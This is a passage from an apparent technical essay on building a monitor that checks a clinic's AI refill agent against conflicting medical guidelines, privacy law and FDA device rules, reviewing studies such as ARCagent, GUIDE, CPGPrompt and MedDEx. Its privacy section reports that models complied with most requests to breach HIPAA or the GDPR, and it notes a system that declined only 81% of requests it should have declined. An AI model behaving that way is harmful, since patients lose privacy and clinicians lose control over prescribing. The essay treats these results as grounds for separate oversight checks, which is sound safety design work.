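In their system, a language model extracts the recommendations about drugs, links the terms to standard medical codes and rewrites each recommendation as a rule with a condition C and an action A. A solver then compares the rules in pairs. Two rules can conflict if their actions oppose each other and some patient could meet both conditions, which means that

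C₁ ∧ C₂

can be true. The table uses eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood.

| How the conditions relate | Example | Pairs found | Pairs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | Recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with kidney disease; never give one to a patient with symptoms of low blood pressure | 2,442 | 20 |
| One includes the other | Never give metformin if eGFR is below 30; avoid it if eGFR is below 45 | 115 | 40 |
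| They are the same | Continue the SGLT2 inhibitor if the patient is on dialysis; stop it if the patient is on dialysis | 37 | 37 |

By these counts, 94% of the conflicts come from overlaps, although the study's abstract gives 90.6%. Many of the overlaps are probably less serious than they seem from that percentage, because a doctor would normally read the warning about low blood pressure as an exception to the recommendation. The two metformin rules both advise against the drug and differ only in strength. The 37 pairs in the last row are harder to reconcile, because they give incompatible advice for exactly the same patients.

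The test contained 97 conflicts, 69 pairs of redundant rules and 60 unrelated pairs. The system achieved an F1 score of 0.861 for conflicts, while GPT-5, the best of four language models without a solver, achieved 0.298 and found only 19% of the conflicts. The test favours the solver in two ways. The researchers built it from the system's own output, which experts then corrected, so it probably leaves out conflicts that the system missed. Overlaps are also by far the most common kind of conflict, but they make up only a fifth of those in the test. The four language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

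Translating recommendations into rules was less reliable than the comparison. An expert checked 565 rules and judged 80.1% exactly right. More than half of the errors involved lost context, as when a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) became a rule for everyone. A monitor should therefore keep the section heading with each passage.

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) relied on a prepared list of conflicts instead. The system answers questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), which has six coexisting sets of diagnostic criteria. The British guideline body NICE and the German institute IQWiG assessed the same trial but disagree about cognitive behavioural therapy. NICE rejects it as a primary treatment, while IQWiG reports a short-term benefit.

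ARCagent draws on 1,706 passages from ten sources and a register of four conflicts, over exercise therapy, behavioural therapy, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. It handles a question in four steps:

1. A program compares the question with a list of phrases for each registered conflict.
2. If one matches, the program looks up the positions of the sources it has retrieved.
3. If the positions differ, the prompt requires the model to present both and name their sources.
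4. If no phrase matches, the program ranks the disputed passages lower so that the answer doesn't raise an irrelevant dispute.

A monitor would have to change the last step, because an agent's proposed action will rarely contain words that reveal a dispute.

The test had 1,200 questions. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the answers by the share of expected points they covered. Three medical graduate students also rated a sample of 50 question-answer pairs. The first two rows and the last use the same underlying model.

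| System | All questions | Conflicts between guidelines | Questions it should decline | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 without retrieval | 91.1 | 87.6 | 76.1 | 94.1 |
| ARCagent with simpler retrieval | 89.3 | 86.2 | 74.3 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 71.7 | 90.8 |
| ARCagent | 95.3 | 92.5 | 81.2 | 93.6 |

Simpler retrieval did slightly worse than no retrieval, so giving a model several contradictory guidelines doesn't by itself improve its answers. ARCagent had the highest automatic scores, but the students rated Grok alone slightly higher. The sample was small, so the advantage of the full system is uncertain. The register makes the system's behaviour more predictable, but only for the four conflicts it contains. A clinic could use a solver to find possible conflicts and have a clinician decide which ones to add to the register.

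### Flagging a conflict and settling it

A monitor flags a conflict by showing a person that two sources disagree and which patients this affects. Settling the conflict means choosing what to do for a particular patient. In the low blood pressure example, a solver can find the conflict from the two rules alone. To settle it, a doctor has to weigh long-term kidney protection against the immediate danger, and may also consider what the patient wants.

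A monitor can resolve some apparent conflicts between guidelines without medical judgment. NICE's 2021 guideline on ME/CFS reversed NICE's earlier advice on exercise therapy, so the older advice no longer applies. A guideline may also exclude the patient's age group, or a law may decide the question. But if the guidelines come from different bodies, the newer one isn't necessarily right.

The order in which a message presents conflicting guidance can also favour one side. In a published example, ARCagent's answer on exercise therapy begins with the statement that major guidelines no longer recommend it, then mentions the German institute's different assessment. That may be a fair summary of the field, but a hurried reader could stop after the first sentence. When a monitor refers a conflict to a doctor, it should show the two passages side by side, with their dates and the patient groups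 they cover.

### How quickly guidelines age

In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They estimated that about 10% of such guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and recommended checking them every three years. The older a still-valid guideline was, the more likely it was to become outdated in the next year.

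Newer evidence suggests that a three-year interval is too long for clinical reference works. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared US editions of *BMJ Best Practice* from December 2025 and September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 topics in those nine months. The clinical advice changed in 140 of them, about 40% of the collection's 354 US topics. The publisher updates this work continuously, so the figure partly reflects its editing schedule and doesn't show how fast formal guidelines go out of date.

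The researchers also wrote 630 cases that depended on the changed advice and tested seven Gemini models on them. Without any reference text, 70.9% of the answers followed the new advice on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points and the new edition by 15.0. With the old edition in the prompt, every model did worse than with no text.

A monitor with an outdated guideline can therefore give worse advice than a monitor with no guideline. When a guideline passes its expiry date, the monitor should stop presenting it as current and tell the clinician how old it is. The monitor does keep using the lender's retention rule while a check is overdue, because a statute remains in force until somebody changes it.

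### Updating guidelines with AI agents

A monitor might search for newer studies itself when a guideline is old. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of this work for experts who write guidelines. Its language-model agents break down the clinical question, search for studies, screen them, extract the data, rate the quality of the evidence and draft a recommendation. Experts approve the question and the search plan, resolve disagreements between parallel agents and make the final decision.

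The researchers tested GUIDE on 12 clinical questions from four NICE guidelines on eye diseases, with a senior specialist taking part. They compared the results with NICE's own work and then repeated the test with a single automated agent for each step and no expert.

| Measure | GUIDE with an expert | Automated agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found | 88.85% | 79.80% |
| Selected studies that were relevant | 84.60% | 66.09% |
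| Data extracted correctly | 98.02% | 85.30% |
| Agreement with NICE on certainty of evidence | 86.06% | 68.78% |

GUIDE's recommendations agreed with NICE's in 91.67% of cases, equivalent to 11 out of 12. Each question took 162 minutes on average, including 47 minutes of the expert's time. But the researchers tested each step separately, using NICE's original material, so search errors couldn't affect the recommendations. GUIDE could do worse when run from start to finish, although the researchers report that it also performed well that way on six newer datasets.

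All the remaining extraction errors were missing numbers. The system flagged values for an expert when two agents disagreed, but if both missed a number, there was no disagreement to flag. The same would happen if two models misread a clause in the same way.

In a real update of a guideline on lenses for cataract surgery, 13.3% of evaluators agreed with the ten-year-old recommendation and 66.7% with the GUIDE-assisted one. The difference between the GUIDE-assisted update and one written by people alone was not statistically significant. The results support using such agents to prepare a revision for experts, but not letting a monitor rewrite medical advice by itself, since performance fell without the experts.

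### From Arden Syntax to language models

People have written medical guidelines as computer programs for decades. Arden Syntax, an early format, expresses a decision as a rule that a hospital system can run, such as an alert about a dangerous laboratory value. It had no standard way to describe patient data, so hospitals had to adapt the rules to their own records. PROforma, another early format, also ran clinical decision rules on structured data.

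The current standard is Clinical Quality Language (CQL), from the health-data standards body HL7. It works with several standard data formats and has one version for people to read and another for computers to run. US national quality programmes use it to measure care. According to Xie and Du, translating a guideline into CQL still takes experts a lot of manual work because the exclusions are often ambiguous.

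Language models can help translate guidelines into code. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a model extracted 4,750 possible recommendations from 841 guideline documents, and the researchers kept 3,796. After automatic checks, 2,793 of these became working Python functions, while about a quarter never became usable code. The researchers used the functions to train medical models, but a monitor could run similar ones.

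Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, had a model turn three guidelines into decision trees, which people then checked and corrected. For each patient, GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question at every branch, and the system logs the answers. The table gives F1 scores for choosing the exact pathway. It also gives the scores that a program that referred everybody would get on the simpler question of whether to refer a patient.

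| Guideline | Cases | Exact pathway | Referral score if everybody is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Lower back pain | 99 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

CPGPrompt's own referral scores ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, and it missed no patient who needed a referral. This result means little because nearly all the invented patients needed one (see the last column). The pathway scores are more informative. CPGPrompt had trouble with symptoms the patient did not have in the headache guideline, and with the timing of symptoms in the back-pain guideline. Prostate cancer was easier because its pathways depend on laboratory values. A model wrote the cases from the decision trees, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake in a tree.

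*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model should follow the tree at all. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads the patient's record and fills in a form, a program applies the guideline to the form, and the model writes the recommendation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the program, and the researchers reviewed it. The table compares MedDEx with the best method in which the model applied the guideline itself.

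| Test and small model used | Model applies the guideline | Program applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the guideline's conclusion, Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 96.3% |
| Reaching the guideline's conclusion, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 92.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions on cancer guidelines, Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Exact stage of lung cancer from English records, Qwen3-8B | 10.9% | 31.9% |

The program helped most when the guideline led to a definite conclusion. On the multiple-choice questions, the program often left several options, and the model still had to choose among them. The low figure for cancer stages suggests that the small model often misread the record, so the program applied the rules to wrong facts. A clinic that wants to check refills with a program therefore has to test how accurately its monitor reads patient files. When a file has a reliable field for the fact, as in the program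 checks on medical records described earlier, the monitor should use that field.

A monitor also shouldn't require one particular route to a decision. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) describes British and Brazilian guidelines on chest pain that recommend the same blood test after different steps. A program that compared a doctor's reasoning with only one guideline would mark valid reasoning as an error. The monitor can avoid this by checking the proposed action instead of the steps that led to it.

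### Automated privacy checks

Privacy law is binding, so a monitor has a better reason to block an action that breaks it. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports that 15 models, given no privacy warning, complied with about 86% of 81 requests that would breach HIPAA or the GDPR, such as requests to share more of a record than necessary. Instructing the models to follow both laws reduced the violations but didn't end them. The models are more than a year old, but the result is a reason to check an agent's messages separately instead of relying on its instructions. All 81 requests were improper, so the test doesn't show how often a cautious model would refuse a lawful one.

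*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) tests such a separate check. One agent writes reports on denied insurance claims, and a compliance agent replaces identifying details before release. The 100 drafts contained 280 identifiers. After the check, a language model judged 98 of the reports fully compliant with HIPAA, the GDPR and a rule on keeping insurers anonymous.

The figures are less impressive than they look because 138 of the 280 identifiers were insurers' names, 141 were claim numbers and only one matched a pattern for protected health information. The test therefore shows that the agent can replace names and numbers of known kinds, but gives little evidence about how it handles medical details in free text. A language model's approval is also weaker evidence than a privacy lawyer's.

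Removing identifiers is only part of compliance, because HIPAA allows many disclosures. The refill agent has to send the patient's name and medicine to the pharmacy, and a filter that removed them would make the order useless. Sending the same message to the patient's employer would normally require the patient's permission. The monitor therefore has to check who will receive the data and why, which a pattern search can't determine.

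The search for the rule and the judgment about the case also need to be tested together. In a study of Android apps, Zhang and colleagues found that some models were good at finding the relevant privacy provision and others at judging the violation. A clinic that tested only the judgment, with the right provision already in the prompt, could overestimate how well the whole monitor works.

### When the monitor may be a medical device

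A monitor that gives medical advice may itself need to comply with device law. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
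- It supports a healthcare professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on these criteria, replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software giving a single recommendation used to fail the third criterion, but the FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also no longer treats support for time-critical decisions as a reason to fail that criterion, according to the National Law Review.

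Enforcement discretion means the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements, though the software may still legally be a device. A monitor that stored the rule as "single recommendations are exempt" would misstate the law. The guidance is the agency's interpretation of the four criteria in the statute.

The clinic's monitor can let a doctor review the basis for its advice by showing two guideline passages, the relevant laboratory value and the source of each. Silently blocking a treatment because of a guideline removes that opportunity and makes the fourth criterion harder to meet. The exclusion also covers only support for professionals. The FDA states that its device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device, so the clinic should get legal advice before its refill agent recommends anything to a patient. Checking whether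 a prescriber has signed an order probably raises fewer questions, because it involves no medical recommendation.

Rules for agents may change. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper covers functions from simple risk scores to prescribing medicine autonomously. But FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so a monitor should not treat its questions as rules.

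### A refill assistant with no specification

Suppose a patient with diabetes asks the clinic's agent for another three months of an SGLT2 inhibitor. She started dialysis after her last appointment. The monitor has found one binding rule and two guidelines:

- US federal law allows a pharmacy to refill a prescription medicine only if the prescriber has authorised it, either in the original prescription or later.
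- One guideline recommends continuing the medicine during dialysis.
- The other recommends stopping it.

The two guidelines are modelled on a pair that Xie and Du found in China, and the example assumes that the clinic's sources disagree in the same way. If the monitor enforced the guidelines as prohibitions, it would forbid both continuing the medicine and stopping it. The expected-loss calculation used for the lender can't resolve this conflict either, because neither option breaks a binding rule.

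| Situation | Monitor's response |
|---|---|
| No authorised refills remain, and the agent tries to approve one itself | Block the order and send the request to the prescriber |
| The agent tries to change the dose | Block the change and send it to the prescriber |
| Refills remain, but the patient has started dialysis | Refer the question to the prescriber, with both guideline passages and their dates |
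| The file doesn't show whether the patient is on dialysis | Ask the clinic's staff for that fact |
| The prescriber continues the medicine after reading both passages | Allow the refill and record the decision and the reason |

A program should enforce the first two rows. Relying on the model to decline isn't enough, since even ARCagent scored only 81.2% on questions it should have declined, including requests for prescriptions.

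The referral needs a deadline because delay also affects the patient. Holding the order until she runs out of tablets in effect follows the guideline that recommends stopping, while releasing it before anyone answers follows the other guideline. The monitor should therefore check how many tablets she has left. If she has two weeks' supply, the question can wait for her usual doctor, but if she takes her last tablet tonight, the monitor should contact the clinician on call.
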